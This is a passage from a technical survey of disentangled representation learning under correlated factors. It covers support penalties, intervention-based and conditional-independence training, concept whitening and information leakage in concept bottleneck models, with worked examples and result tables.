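where $d$ is the difference between the two factors after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1, and $\sigma$ is the width of the band of common combinations, as a fraction of the factors' range. A smaller $\sigma$ means a stronger correlation. For factors with many evenly spaced values, the study's values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 correspond to correlation coefficients of about 0.77, 0.40 and 0.16.

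To measure entanglement, they trained decision trees to predict the factors from the latents and recorded how important each latent was for each factor. They then linked each factor to the latents whose importance for it exceeded a threshold. The entanglement score of two factors is the highest threshold at which the factors are still connected through shared latents.

| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | Independent | Typical other pair |
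|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle (azimuth) | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two movements of the robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

On Shapes3D the effect is large. The factors hardly mix when the correlation is weak, which fits the proposition, and this pattern appeared with all six methods. On the other data sets the effect is much smaller, though its size depends on the measure. A version of the score based on mutual information rises from 0.14 to 0.34 on dSprites. On MPI3D it starts at 0.49 and rises only to 0.54, so the two arm movements were already hard to separate when they were independent.

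In the most disentangled of the 180 models trained on the strongest Shapes3D correlation, one latent changed size and viewing angle together along the line of common combinations, and another moved them across that line, as the Gaussian example predicts. The model separated the other factors well, which is why scores averaged over all factors barely reflected the problem.

### Repairing the latents with a few labels or with pairs

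If a model has mixed two factors but kept all the information about them, a small correction is enough to separate them. In the Gaussian example, $c_1 \approx 0.95u_1 + 0.32u_2$ and $c_2 \approx 0.95u_1 - 0.32u_2$, so the correction only requires estimating a few coefficients. Träuble and colleagues used labels for the two factors to find the two latents that mixed them, fitted a linear regression, and replaced the latents with its predictions. On Shapes3D with $\sigma = 0.2$, 100 labels reduced the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17. With 1,000 or 10,000 labels it was still 0.15, about twice the level of the other pairs, so the remaining error was not due to too few labels.

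The regression can fail if the mixture involves more than two latents, or if a factor such as colour has no natural order. The alternative for those cases was a small neural network trained on 1,000 labels, sampled so that the two factors were independent. It reduced the score for object colour and size from 0.30 to 0.16, but the score for colour and viewing angle only fell from 0.25 to 0.20.

Another fix uses pairs of pictures that differ in one factor, without labels for which one. The encoder gives each picture a distribution for each latent, and the method compares the two pictures' distributions. It treats latents whose distributions differ little as unchanged, replaces their distributions with a shared average, and trains the decoder to reconstruct both pictures from the result.

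This works because averaging a latent that mixes factors loses information the decoder needs. Suppose two pictures show the same person, but with longer feet in one. If the latents are the sum and the difference of foot length and height, both change between the pictures, so averaging either one loses information. If foot length has its own latent, the model can average all the others without losing anything.

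The models could learn to separate correlated factors even from pairs that preserved the correlation. For 360 of the models, whenever the changing factor in a pair was one of the correlated two, its new value came from its usual distribution given the other factor, so the change was typically small. Regardless of the strength of the correlation, these models often reached a perfect score on DCI disentanglement, a standard measure that is highest when each latent helps to predict only one factor.

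That is a much better result than any of the unsupervised methods achieved, but the pairs provide a lot of information. Something has to guarantee that everything else stayed the same. A video of a moving robot arm might come close, since most of the scene stays fixed between frames. It would be much harder to find two photographs that differ only in whether an animal can fly. Naming the latents also still requires a few labels.

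### Combinations missing from the training data

Some of the entangled models could still reconstruct combinations absent from their training data. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the most extreme mismatch of size and viewing angle is about 270,000 times less likely than a combination on the line, and Träuble and colleagues treat its probability as zero. The most disentangled model reconstructed the six pictures they gave it with such combinations. The pictures' latents also fell where extending the pattern of the training data would place them. Plots of the latents for four more models showed a similar pattern.

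These were a few selected models trained on simple scenes, so the finding shows only that such extrapolation is possible. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) is more cautious and cites work by Montero and colleagues (2022) that raised concerns about how much disentanglement helps with new combinations. Reconstructing an object is also easier than controlling its factors separately. The model that reconstructed a large object from an unfamiliar angle still had no latent that changed only the object's size.

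### Requiring every combination instead of independence

Roth and colleagues require the latents to have factorised support instead of being independent. They note that Wang and Jordan (2021) had already reached the same principle, starting instead from a causal definition of disentanglement, and had proposed a similar penalty, the independence-of-support score.

Roth and colleagues compute their penalty as follows:

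1. Encode a batch of pictures.
2. For each pair of latents, combine every value that one takes in the batch with every value that the other takes.
3. For each of these combinations, find the distance to the nearest one that a picture in the batch actually has.
4. Take the largest of these distances, and add up the results for all pairs of latents.

As a formula, with $n$ running over the pictures in the batch and $(a,b)$ over the combinations in step 2, the penalty is

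$$\sum_{i<j}\;\max_{(a,b)}\;\min_{n}\;\big\|(a,b) - (z_i^{(n)}, z_j^{(n)})\big\|.$$

The inner part is a Hausdorff distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets are. Training minimises the penalty together with the reconstruction error, because a model could otherwise bring the penalty to zero by giving every picture the same latents.

Suppose foot length and height each range from 0 to 1 and every combination occurs. Plotted against each other, the correct latents fill a square, and with enough pictures the penalty is close to zero, however strong the correlation. If the latents are rotated by 45 degrees, so that they encode the sum and difference instead, the square stands on one corner. The largest sum never occurs with the largest difference, so the corners of the surrounding box are empty. The nearest picture to each of these corners is 0.5 away, so the penalty is 0.5.

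This only works if the factors have limited ranges. Gaussian factors can take any values, and so can their sum and difference, so comparing supports cannot distinguish the two descriptions. In a batch of ordinary size, the penalty may favour the wrong description. With a correlation of 0.8, the correct latents form a narrow cloud that leaves two large corners of its bounding box empty, while the rescaled sum and difference form a round cloud that fills more of its bounding box.

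Roth and colleagues trained more than 20,000 models to test the penalty. The table gives median DCI disentanglement scores on Shapes3D, where 100 is perfect. In the correlated settings, $\sigma$ was 0.1 for separate pairs and 0.2 when one factor was correlated with all the others. The factors were always uncorrelated in the test pictures.

| Training data | β-VAE | Support penalty instead of the β-VAE's prior term | β-VAE with support penalty |
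|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | 70.7 | 78.3 | 91.2 |
| One correlated pair | 71.6 | 77.8 | 80.9 |
| Two correlated pairs | 55.6 | 56.0 | 67.6 |
| Three correlated pairs | 37.1 | 47.5 | 47.9 |
| One factor correlated with all others | 38.0 | 46.2 | 63.5 |

The penalty helps in every row, but the scores still fall as more factors become correlated. On dSprites with one correlated pair, it raised the β-VAE's score from 9.5 to 19.7, which is still very low. These results also come from well-tuned settings, and using a disentanglement score to choose settings requires knowing the true factors. Roth and colleagues suggest using the support penalty as a guide instead, since it needs no labels. The penalty tracked the disentanglement scores, but less closely when the training correlations were stronger.

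The penalty is applied to pairs of latents because no realistic data set could contain every combination of many factors. It therefore misses links among larger groups, such as the rule that connects the rows and columns of a Sudoku board.

### Criteria based on how factors change the picture

Another approach relies on how each factor changes the image, regardless of how often combinations of factors occur. Simon and colleagues' criterion is that different factors should change the image in perpendicular directions. This helps explain why VAEs trained on correlated data learn sums and differences of the factors in particular.

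A VAE's encoder normally gives each latent its own variance, with no covariance between latents. Simon and colleagues cite earlier proofs that this pushes the latents towards perpendicular effects. To test how much that matters, they replaced the encoder's distribution with a more flexible one that allows covariance, but kept the independent prior. DCI disentanglement fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D (on a 0 to 1 scale, averaged over ten seeds). If the independent prior were mainly responsible for the VAE's disentanglement, the flexible version should have done at least as well, because it can match that prior more closely.

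Suppose that foot length and height change the picture in perpendicular directions and equally strongly. The latents $u_1$ and $u_2$ are then independent and also have perpendicular effects. The other independent pair, $z_1 = c_1$ and $z_2 = (c_2 - 0.8c_1)/0.6$, does not have perpendicular effects, because both latents change height. Requiring latents to be independent and have perpendicular effects therefore selects the mixture that Träuble and colleagues observed.

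Simon and colleagues replace independence with factorised support over a limited range, which rules out the sum and difference in this example and leaves foot length and height. The limits matter here too, because an unbounded space can be mapped into a box in infinitely many ways, each giving different latents. They describe enforcing perpendicularity efficiently in high dimensions as an open problem.

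They treat perpendicular effects as part of the definition of a meaningful factor, so they do not expect anyone to check for them in a data set. That is reasonable for discovering factors but less helpful for someone who already has a list of human concepts, because people did not choose their words to have perpendicular effects. For instance, making an object look heavier often involves making it look larger, so the effects of "heavy" and "large" on a picture overlap.

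*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) develops a family of such criteria. The strictest requires each factor to affect a separate set of pixels. The paper proves that if the true factors and the learned latents both have this property, each learned latent (or group of latents) corresponds to one true factor, though the order of the factors and the way each one is encoded may differ. The true factors must also be *irreducible*, meaning they cannot be split into parts that affect separate pixels. Otherwise a model could combine part of one factor with part of another.

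The criterion does not depend on the factors' distribution, so a correlation of 0.8 makes no difference. It requires that each factor can vary a little around every possible combination, and that the set of combinations meets some conditions on its overall shape. The support does not have to be factorised. For example, the position of a ball on a round field meets these conditions, although some pairs of coordinate values fall outside the field.

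The assumption that each factor affects separate pixels suits non-overlapping objects much better than it suits attributes, since an object's size and colour affect many of the same pixels. A looser version allows two factors to share pixels as long as neither factor's set of pixels contains the other's. Matthes and colleagues point out that this permits shadows, reflections and partial occlusion. The looser version also requires, among other things, that the learned decoder have no more pixel-to-latent connections than the true one.

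Even the looser version can exclude ordinary attributes. In a drawing of an evenly coloured disc, a small change in size affects only the pixels at the edge, while a change in colour affects the edge and the interior. The pixels that size affects are a subset of those that colour affects, so the two factors fail the test even though people can easily tell them apart.

### Recombining latents from two pictures

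*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (Jung, Lee and Hong, 2025) also starts from factorised support, but tests it by generating images. The method encodes two images, swaps a random subset of their latents, and decodes the mixture. If each latent holds one factor and all combinations are possible, the result should be a valid image.

Training uses two losses in addition to reconstruction. The first uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, that was trained beforehand and stays fixed. This loss pushes the mixed pictures towards ones to which the diffusion model assigns high probability. With this loss alone, the decoder could ignore the latents and produce any realistic picture. The second loss therefore re-encodes the mixed picture and requires the resulting latents to be closer to the mixed latents than to those of unrelated pictures.

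The rule for mixing latents from two pictures determines whether the latents learn to represent attributes or objects. For attributes, each latent position must be filled from one picture or the other, so that a face cannot have two noses. For objects, any latent can replace any other, because a scene can contain any selection of objects. Jung and colleagues can combine both rules by reserving some latents for attributes such as artistic style and the rest for objects. They report the best DCI score for attributes among the methods they compared, and results close to the best for objects.

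This approach has a problem when factors are correlated. Factorised support requires only that a combination be possible, but the diffusion model's realism loss is lower for likelier combinations. If the diffusion model learned from pictures in which foot length and height have a correlation of 0.8, exchanging the correct latents will often produce a person to whom the model assigns a low probability. Exchanging latents for the sum and difference, which are independent, will exactly preserve the original distribution of foot length and height. The realism loss therefore favours entangled latents, for essentially the same reason as a VAE's prior does. Training the diffusion model on a broader collection of pictures, in which the unusual combinations are more common, could reduce the problem.

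### Intervening on the factors

An intervention sets a factor to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes. Researchers in causal representation learning try to recover causal variables from raw data such as pictures. They use interventions to find factors that they cannot identify from observation alone.

Suppose a simulator produces a second set of pictures in which it draws each person's foot length from the same distribution as before but ignores their height. The correlation is 0.8 in the original set and 0 in the new one. Consider a latent $a_1c_1 + a_2c_2$, where the weights are unknown. Its variance is

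$$a_1^2 + a_2^2 + 1.6\,a_1a_2 \quad \text{in the original set, and} \quad a_1^2 + a_2^2 \quad \text{in the new one.}$$

These are equal only if $a_1$ or $a_2$ is zero. The only weighted sums whose variance stays the same are therefore foot length and height themselves. The pictures don't need labels, as long as we know which set each one belongs to. The change between the sets is essential. Looking only for latents that are independent in both sets would give the sum and difference again.

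If the simulator also changes how much foot length varies, height keeps its variance, because changing people's feet does not affect their height. But one mixture of height and foot length also keeps its variance. Another set of pictures, with an intervention on height, generally resolves this ambiguity. When the pictures depend nonlinearly on the factors, comparing variances is no longer enough, and the guarantees require stronger assumptions.

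Träuble and colleagues trained their remaining 1,020 models on pairs produced by interventions. In 720 of them, the two correlated factors had a common cause, so the changed factor could take any value. In the other 300, one factor caused the other, and only the cause could take any value while the effect stayed fixed. The factors separated about as well as with the observational pairs, which suggests that knowing that a single factor changed mattered more than breaking the correlation.

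Interventions are easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere. Träuble and colleagues mention sex and race as attributes that may be impossible to change in a person, and these are often the attributes that matter most for fairness. One could edit a picture of the person instead, but would have to assume that the edit changes nothing else.

### Applying the criteria to the 1,000 pictures

In the 1,000-picture collection, "bird" and "flies" occur in all four combinations, so with exact latents of 0 and 1 the support penalty is zero over the whole collection. The rarest combination, things that fly but aren't birds, has only 20 pictures. A random batch of 64 would contain none of them about 27% of the time, and the penalty would then be 1 even though the latents are correct. With a batch of 256, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

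For "animal" and "bird", exact latents always incur a penalty of 1, whatever the batch size, because every picture is at least that far from "bird but not animal". No other coding of the two concepts into two yes-or-no latents does better, because only three of the four possible combinations occur. To reach zero without losing information, one latent must encode all three cases, as a version of the "kind" concept, and the other must be constant.

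Simon and colleagues make the same distinction. Their assumption fails if one factor determines another, but holds if one factor only makes a particular value of the other likely, as in this collection, where 90% of birds fly.

Recombination gives similar results. Combining "bird" from a picture of an eagle with "does not fly" from a picture of a lorry should produce a flightless bird, and the collection contains 40. Combining "bird" from the eagle with "not an animal" from the lorry cannot produce any valid picture. Combining "dog" with "flies" also fails if the diffusion model has seen only this collection, even though a picture of a flying dog is possible.

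Correlated factors are less of a problem when training uses pairs that differ in one factor. If "animal" and "bird" are the only two factors, replacing a lorry with a dog changes only "animal", and replacing the dog with a sparrow changes only "bird". Such pairs could help to distinguish the two concepts, but not to control them separately. Once "dog" is added as a factor, replacing a dog with a sparrow changes two labels. Changing only "bird" would then require a cat or another animal that is neither a dog nor a bird, and the collection has none.

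Editing a bird's wings so that it can no longer fly is an intervention on "flies". Turning a bird into a lorry will usually change "flies" as well, because being a bird is one of the causes of flying. No intervention can break the link between "animal" and "bird", because a bird is an animal by definition.

The criteria based on perpendicular directions or separate pixels do not directly apply to any of these labels, because the criteria describe the effect of small changes and a yes-or-no label cannot change by a small amount. Graded labels could be used instead, for example to describe a lorry gradually turning into a bird, but every pixel that made the picture more like a bird would also make it more like an animal.

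Even for "bird" and "flies", latents can have factorised support without matching the concepts. There are 24 ways to assign the four combinations of the two concepts to the four settings of two yes-or-no latents. All 24 have factorised support, but each latent tracks a single concept in only eight of them. In one of the other 16, one latent tracks "flies" and the other is on when exactly one of the two concepts applies. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on the architecture of the encoder and decoder to find the right factors. One labelled picture of each combination would be enough to identify the correct assignment.

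## Training with a label for every concept

A hundred labels were enough to partly separate two factors that unsupervised training had mixed. But even labelling every picture for every concept doesn't prevent the mixing altogether, because a latent can often predict its own concept better by also using evidence about a correlated one.

Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, compared three objectives for training with full labels:

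1. *Labels alone.* Training only rewards each latent for predicting its own concept.
2. *Labels and independence.* Training also minimises the mutual information between the latents, $I(z_1;z_2)$.
3. *Labels and conditional independence.* Training instead minimises the mutual information that remains between the latents once one knows either concept, $I(z_1;z_2|c_1)$ and $I(z_1;z_2|c_2)$.

### A regression with two correlated concepts

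Take foot length $c_1$ and body height $c_2$ again, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.8. The model sees a noisy measurement of each, $x_1 = c_1 + n_1$ and $x_2 = c_2 + n_2$, where the noise terms are independent and have variance 0.1. Funke and colleagues solved a problem of this form exactly for all three objectives. (They print the noise variance as 0.01, but with so little noise, labels alone would explain 99.0% of the variance in training. Their published figures follow from 0.1.)

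With labels alone, the best prediction comes from ordinary least squares, which is easiest to follow through the sum and difference of the measurements. The sum has a signal variance of 3.6 and a noise variance of 0.2, so the best estimate of $c_1 + c_2$ is $3.6/3.8 \approx 0.95$ times the measured sum. The difference has a signal variance of only 0.4 and the same noise, so its factor is $0.4/0.6 \approx 0.67$. Adding the two estimates and halving the result gives

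$$\hat c_1 = 0.81x_1 + 0.14x_2.$$

The latent for foot length therefore includes some of the measured height, which helps to correct for the noise in $x_1$.

Rescaling the sum and the difference to have the same variance and then rotating them gives independent latents. A rotation of 45 degrees predicts the labels best and yields $\hat c_1 = 1.07x_1 - 0.46x_2$. The negative weight removes what the latent for foot length would otherwise share with the latent for height, which includes some information about foot length.

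For conditional independence, write $z_1 = a_1x_1 + a_2x_2$ and $z_2 = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$. Once one knows $c_1$, the measurement $x_1$ varies only through its noise, with variance 0.1, while $x_2$ still has variance $0.36 + 0.1 = 0.46$. Knowing $c_2$ reverses the two. The latents are conditionally independent if

$$0.1\,a_1b_1 + 0.46\,a_2b_2 = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.46\,a_1b_1 + 0.1\,a_2b_2 = 0,$$

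which requires both $a_1b_1$ and $a_2b_2$ to be zero. Unless one of the latents is empty, each must use a single measurement, and the labels determine which one. The best prediction is then $\hat c_1 = x_1/1.1 \approx 0.91x_1$. (Funke and colleagues print a weight of 1, which would explain 90.0% of the variance, and their figure of 90.9% requires the weight of $1/1.1$.)

If a prediction puts weight $m$ on $x_1$ and $k$ on $x_2$, and the correlation in the test data is $\rho$, its average squared error is

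$$(1-m)^2 + k^2 - 2(1-m)k\rho + 0.1(m^2+k^2).$$

Subtracting this from 1 gives the share of variance explained. Funke and colleagues report the first two rows below, and the formula also gives the third.

| Correlation in the test data | Labels alone | Labels and independence | Labels and conditional independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, as in training | 91.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% |
| 0 | 87.6% | 65.0% | 90.9% |
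| −0.8 | 83.3% | 60.1% | 90.9% |

Requiring conditional independence does one percentage point worse than training on labels alone if the correlation stays the same, and 3.3 points better if it disappears. Labels alone do better as long as the correlation stays above about 0.61. The difference also depends on the noise. Without noise, the measurements determine the concepts, and labels alone would give the correct weights of 1 and 0. Funke and colleagues found that a change in correlation reduced the performance of training on labels alone most when the training correlation was strong and the noise was moderate.

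### Why independent latents lose information

The poor results for independence come from the dependence between foot length and height, not from the noise. Exact latents for dependent concepts cannot be independent. Funke and colleagues prove this by contradiction, but a shorter argument also shows how much information independent latents must lose.

For concepts with discrete values, let $H(c|z)$ be the uncertainty about a concept, in bits, that remains when one knows its latent. It is zero if the latent carries the concept in full. Replacing $c_2$ with $z_2$ can reduce the information it shares with $c_1$ by at most $H(c_2|z_2)$, the part of $c_2$ that the latent is missing. Replacing $c_1$ with $z_1$ can likewise lose at most $H(c_1|z_1)$. Therefore

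$$I(c_1;c_2) \;\le\; I(z_1;z_2) + H(c_1|z_1) + H(c_2|z_2).$$

If the latents are independent, the first term on the right is zero, so the two latents together must be missing at least $I(c_1;c_2)$ bits.

In the 1,000 pictures, "bird" and "flies" share 0.64 bits of information. If their latents are independent, the information each latent lacks about its own concept must add up to at least 0.64 bits. If the latent for "bird" is exact, the latent for "flies" can carry at most 0.31 of the 0.96 bits needed to tell whether something flies, even with more data or a larger network.

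### Making named axes uncorrelated

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, proposed a way to give concepts uncorrelated axes inside an ordinary image classifier. Their module replaces one of the network's normalisation layers and works in three steps:

1. Subtract the average from each of the layer's channels.
2. Multiply by a whitening matrix, which makes the channels uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1.
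3. Rotate the result so that example pictures of concept $j$ score as high as possible, on average, on axis $j$.

Whitened data stay whitened after any rotation, so training can use the example pictures to choose the axes. Training alternates between the network's main task and the rotation, which it updates every 20 batches. The examples can come from a different collection than the main task's pictures. Chen and colleagues trained networks to recognise scenes and took examples of concepts such as "airplane" and "bed" from labelled objects in another set of photographs.

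After one extra pass through the data, the module changed accuracy on scenes by at most 0.6 percentage points across four networks. In a test with seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between pictures of different concepts was 0.05, compared with about 0.74 in a standard network. Adding a loss for classifying each concept on its own axis did not separate the concepts this way. The axes also showed what each layer had learned. The pictures that scored highest on the "airplane" axis had white or grey objects on blue backgrounds in the second layer, while those in the sixteenth layer showed airplanes.

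The unchanged accuracy is weak evidence that the axes match the concepts, because whitening and rotation are reversible and later layers can largely undo them. The low similarity is also desirable only for unrelated concepts, since pictures of dogs should resemble pictures of animals.

A more serious problem is that the independent solution in the regression was itself a whitening followed by a rotation, so concept whitening has the same cost. If two exact labels have correlation $r$, the average correlation between uncorrelated axes and their labels can be at most

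$$\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{1+r}+\sqrt{1-r}\right).$$

This limit is 0.99 for "male" and "blond" in CelebA, where $r \approx -0.31$, so whitening does little harm. It is 0.86 for "bird" and "flies", where $r \approx 0.87$.

Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, prove a general version of this result for linear transformations of the latents. The correlation between latents and labels is highest when the latents can depend on each other freely, lower when they must be uncorrelated, and lowest when each latent must be uncorrelated with every label but its own. In the regression, the three values are 0.96, 0.84 and 0.50. They found the same ordering when they transformed the outputs of three large pretrained image models, using 20 kinds of animal as labels.

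However, the ranking uses the correlations in the training data, so it favours latents that rely partly on evidence for other concepts. Without a constraint, latents learned from labels alone do best in the regression, but they did worse when the correlation changed. The conditionally independent latents have a correlation of 0.95 with their labels and do not have this weakness.

### Shuffling latents among pictures with the same label

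Conditional mutual information is hard to compute for a neural network, so Funke and colleagues minimise it indirectly. Each concept gets its own block of latents, and training repeats these steps:

1. Encode a batch of pictures, and train a linear classifier to predict each concept from its own block.
2. Choose a concept, and take all the pictures in the batch that have the same label for it.
3. Make artificial combinations by joining that concept's block from one of these pictures to all the other blocks from another.
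4. Train a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the artificial combinations from the real ones, and train the encoder to make this impossible.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every value of every concept.

If no discriminator can detect a difference, the block is independent of the others given the label. The version that enforces full independence is the same except that it shuffles across the whole batch.

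Suppose the only concepts are "bird" and "flies". Shuffling the latents across all 1,000 pictures would pair "bird" with "does not fly" in about 25% of the combinations, compared with 4% of the real pictures. A discriminator could easily detect this difference, so the encoder would have to make one or both latents less precise. Shuffling only among birds exchanges the "flies" latents of eagles and ostriches, so 90% of the birds still fly.

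For a test on photographs, Funke and colleagues selected faces from CelebA so that "male" and "smiling" had a correlation of 0.8. Most of the men smiled and most of the women didn't. They trained a small network on 10,260 faces with each objective and measured its errors on new faces with the same correlation:

| | Labels alone | Labels and independence | Labels and conditional independence |
|---|---|---|---|
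| Women not smiling (common) | 4% | 24% | 9% |
| Men smiling (common) | 5% | 28% | 9% |
| Women smiling (rare) | 33% | 11% | 19% |
| Men not smiling (rare) | 49% | 26% | 25% |

Conditional independence roughly halved the errors on men who weren't smiling. Independence did about as well on them, but caused many errors on the common combinations. But if the common combinations make up 90% of the faces, conditional independence leads to errors on about 10% of all faces, compared with 8% for labels alone. Errors are still more than twice as frequent on the rare combinations as on the common ones, so the latents probably still rely on the correlation to some extent.

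With fewer labels, this objective still did better than the other two when the correlation changed. Shuffling for one concept needs no labels for the others, so a picture labelled only "smiling" is still useful.

### Which correlations should a latent ignore?

The shuffling method requires discrete labels, so a length in centimetres would first have to be divided into ranges. The computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of concepts and the number of values each can take, whereas the computation needed to enforce full independence doesn't grow. Rare labels are also a problem. If a concept applies to 2% of pictures, a batch of 100 (the size used for CelebA) contains on average only two that can exchange latents.

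Someone also has to decide in advance which correlations the model should ignore. This is easy when fairness requires that a prediction not depend on a person's race or sex, but less clear for "bird" and "flies". If a branch hides a bird's wings, the fact that most birds fly is useful evidence that this one does, and a model that ignores it will make more mistakes wherever the usual proportion of birds fly. Funke and colleagues suggest comparing several training environments to find out which correlations are stable, but leave this for future work.

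Conditional independence can also fail because of image quality, which is unrelated to the concepts. A blurred photograph makes both foot length and height harder to judge. If the latents become less extreme when a picture is unclear, both will vary with the blur, and therefore with each other, even among people with the same foot length. Training would then penalise the latents for correctly reflecting uncertainty.

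Conditional independence is also weaker than purity. A pure latent is independent of the other latents given its concept's label. But a latent for "bird" could also encode the colour of the sky and still meet the condition, provided that no other latent contained related information.

### Hidden kinds within a concept

Examples with the same label can still differ in ways that correlate with another concept. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (Hu and Chen, 2026) describes motion recordings labelled with an activity and a person. "Walking" includes strolling and brisk walking, and one person may hardly ever walk briskly. Since a brisk walk resembles running, a model may learn to label that person's fast movements as running, which will be wrong if they start walking briskly more often.

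Hu and Chen call these hidden kinds modes. They extend Funke and colleagues' proposition to the case where the modes within a label are correlated with a second concept. They show that if the two latents are conditionally independent given the label alone, either the first doesn't fully identify the mode or the second doesn't fully encode its own concept.

A pure latent for "walking" would not distinguish a stroll from a brisk walk, and an exact one need not, so losing the mode is not necessarily a fault. But the distinction can help a network learn the concept. In one artificial test, examples with one label formed clusters at positions 0, 2 and 4 on a line, and examples with the other label formed clusters at 1, 3 and 5. A network must keep neighbouring clusters apart to predict the label, and enforcing conditional independence given the label alone prevented this.

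Hu and Chen therefore shuffle latents within modes instead of within labels. The modes have no labels, so the method finds them by clustering the latents and updates the clusters during training. A cluster that mixes two modes can bring the original problem back and make the next round of clustering worse. To prevent this, the method learns weights for the artificial combinations and uses them to decide which clusters to split.

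The table gives the accuracy of predicting one concept on seven data sets. In the three image sets, the test pictures reversed the correlations in the training pictures. In the other four, the test data came from new people or new operating conditions.

| | Labels alone | Shuffling within labels | Shuffling within modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digits, in two colours | 79.2% | 58.5% | 85.2% |
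| Sporty or chic clothes, in two colours | 77.8% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| Working or pet dogs, indoors or outdoors | 55.6% | 53.0% | 68.3% |
| Human activity (UCI-HAR) | 71.2% | 71.4% | 86.2% |
| Human activity (RealWorld) | 64.6% | 65.4% | 70.9% |
| Human activity (HHAR) | 80.8% | 80.2% | 88.4% |
| Machine faults | 72.7% | 78.8% | 90.7% |

Funke and colleagues' method did worse than labels alone on all three image sets, but Hu and Chen built those sets to contain hidden correlations. On the other four sets, it did about as well or better. It is also unclear how much of the new method's advantage comes from finding the modes. On the dog pictures, the new method had the highest score even though its clusters matched the true breeds with only 26% accuracy. It also trains its latents to reconstruct the input, which may explain part of the improvement.

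Most human concepts have kinds within them, so this problem is probably common. If the kinds are labelled, such as the breeds of dogs, shuffling within each kind avoids the clustering. Dividing a continuous quantity into ranges creates the same problem, because objects labelled "60 to 80 cm" still differ in length, and their length may correlate with another concept.

### When one concept implies another

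Exact latents for "bird" and "animal" cannot be independent, but they are conditionally independent given the label for "bird". Among pictures with the same "bird" label, an exact latent for "bird" is constant, and a constant is independent of every other variable. The same argument applies to any pair of concepts, nested or not.

Shuffling gives the same result. Exchanging latents across the whole collection would produce "bird but not animal" in 8% of the combinations, but exchanging them only among birds never does, because every bird is an animal. Exchanging them among the other pictures can give a dog a lorry's "animal" latent, or the reverse, but the resulting combinations, "neither" and "animal but not bird", are both possible.

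The reason for wanting conditional independence is much weaker here, though, because it protects a model against a change in the correlation, and "every bird is an animal" will hold in any future data. A photograph that shows only a beak is good evidence for "bird" and equally good evidence for "animal". If both latents respond to the beak, then among pictures of birds both will be higher when the beak is visible, which violates conditional independence. Training would push the model to use the beak for only one of the two concepts, and the model might then give the photograph a high score for "bird" and a low one for "animal".

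Shuffling within modes has the opposite problem. The modes of "animal" in this collection could be birds and dogs. The label for "bird" would then be constant within each mode, so an "animal" latent that also records which animal it is would satisfy the condition. Hu and Chen exclude such cases by assuming that changing one attribute never changes another. "Bird" and "animal" break that assumption, and so do "bird" and "flies", which are causally linked.

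## Reading and changing one concept when others depend on it

If a model has one latent for "bird" and another for "flies", a person can read either one and overwrite it if it looks wrong. People can check and correct the predictions of concept bottleneck models this way. But a latent may carry more information than its name suggests, and overwriting it would then unintentionally remove that information too. Overwriting "bird" may also leave "flies" and "animal" at values that no longer fit.

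### How a concept bottleneck works

In the design Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, an encoder scores each picture from 0 to 1 on every named concept. A label predictor then computes the answer to a task from those scores alone. For a knee X-ray, one concept might be "bone spurs" and the task might be to grade the severity of arthritis. Engineers can train the label predictor on the true concept labels, train it on the scores of an already trained encoder, or train both parts together.

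If a person replaces a score, the label predictor recomputes its answer. Papers on these models call this an intervention, but "correction" avoids confusion with interventions on the world. A correction can also supply new information, as when a radiologist tells the model about bone spurs before it processes the X-ray (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*).

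Many models pass on each concept's logit (its log odds) instead of its probability. Probabilities of 1 and 0 have infinite logits, so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the logit's values for "yes" and the 5th for "no".

### When a latent carries more than its concept

Write $\hat C_i$ for a concept's latent, $C_i$ for its true label and $Y$ for the correct answer to the task. Leakage from the task and leakage between concepts are, respectively,

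$$I(\hat C_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(\hat C_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j).$$

Only the excess counts, since exact latents for dependent concepts must share information.

Suppose a model has a single concept, "bird", and has to predict whether the thing in the picture flies. If it uses the true label for "bird", its best rule is that birds fly and nothing else does, which is right for 940 of the 1,000 pictures. Now suppose it instead uses a latent that is 0.99 for birds that fly, 0.90 for flightless birds, 0.10 for flying vehicles and 0.01 for everything else. Rounded to yes or no, this latent is always right about "bird". But the label predictor can learn that 0.90 means "does not fly" and 0.10 means "flies", and so get all 1,000 pictures right. The latent carries all 0.96 bits of information about whether the thing flies, whereas the true label for "bird" carries only 0.64.

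If a person then confirms the model's answer for "bird" on every picture, accuracy falls back to 94%, because setting the latent to exactly 1 or 0 erases the leaked information.

Comparing the two amounts of information can hide leakage, because

$$I(\hat C_i;Y) - I(C_i;Y) = I(\hat C_i;Y|C_i) - I(C_i;Y|\hat C_i).$$

The right-hand side is the information the latent adds to the true label minus the information it has lost. A latent that adds 0.2 bits and loses 0.2 bits therefore appears to have no leakage. The purity condition, $I(z_i;x|c_i)=0$, doesn't have this problem.

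Two groups drew attention to leakage in 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. They found that a concept's score could be accurate and still depend on irrelevant parts of the picture, such as the background. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that a label predictor can use graded scores to pick up information about other concepts or the task. Sinha and Zhang report that Mahinpei's group also found leakage under joint training, even when the concepts were explicitly decorrelated.

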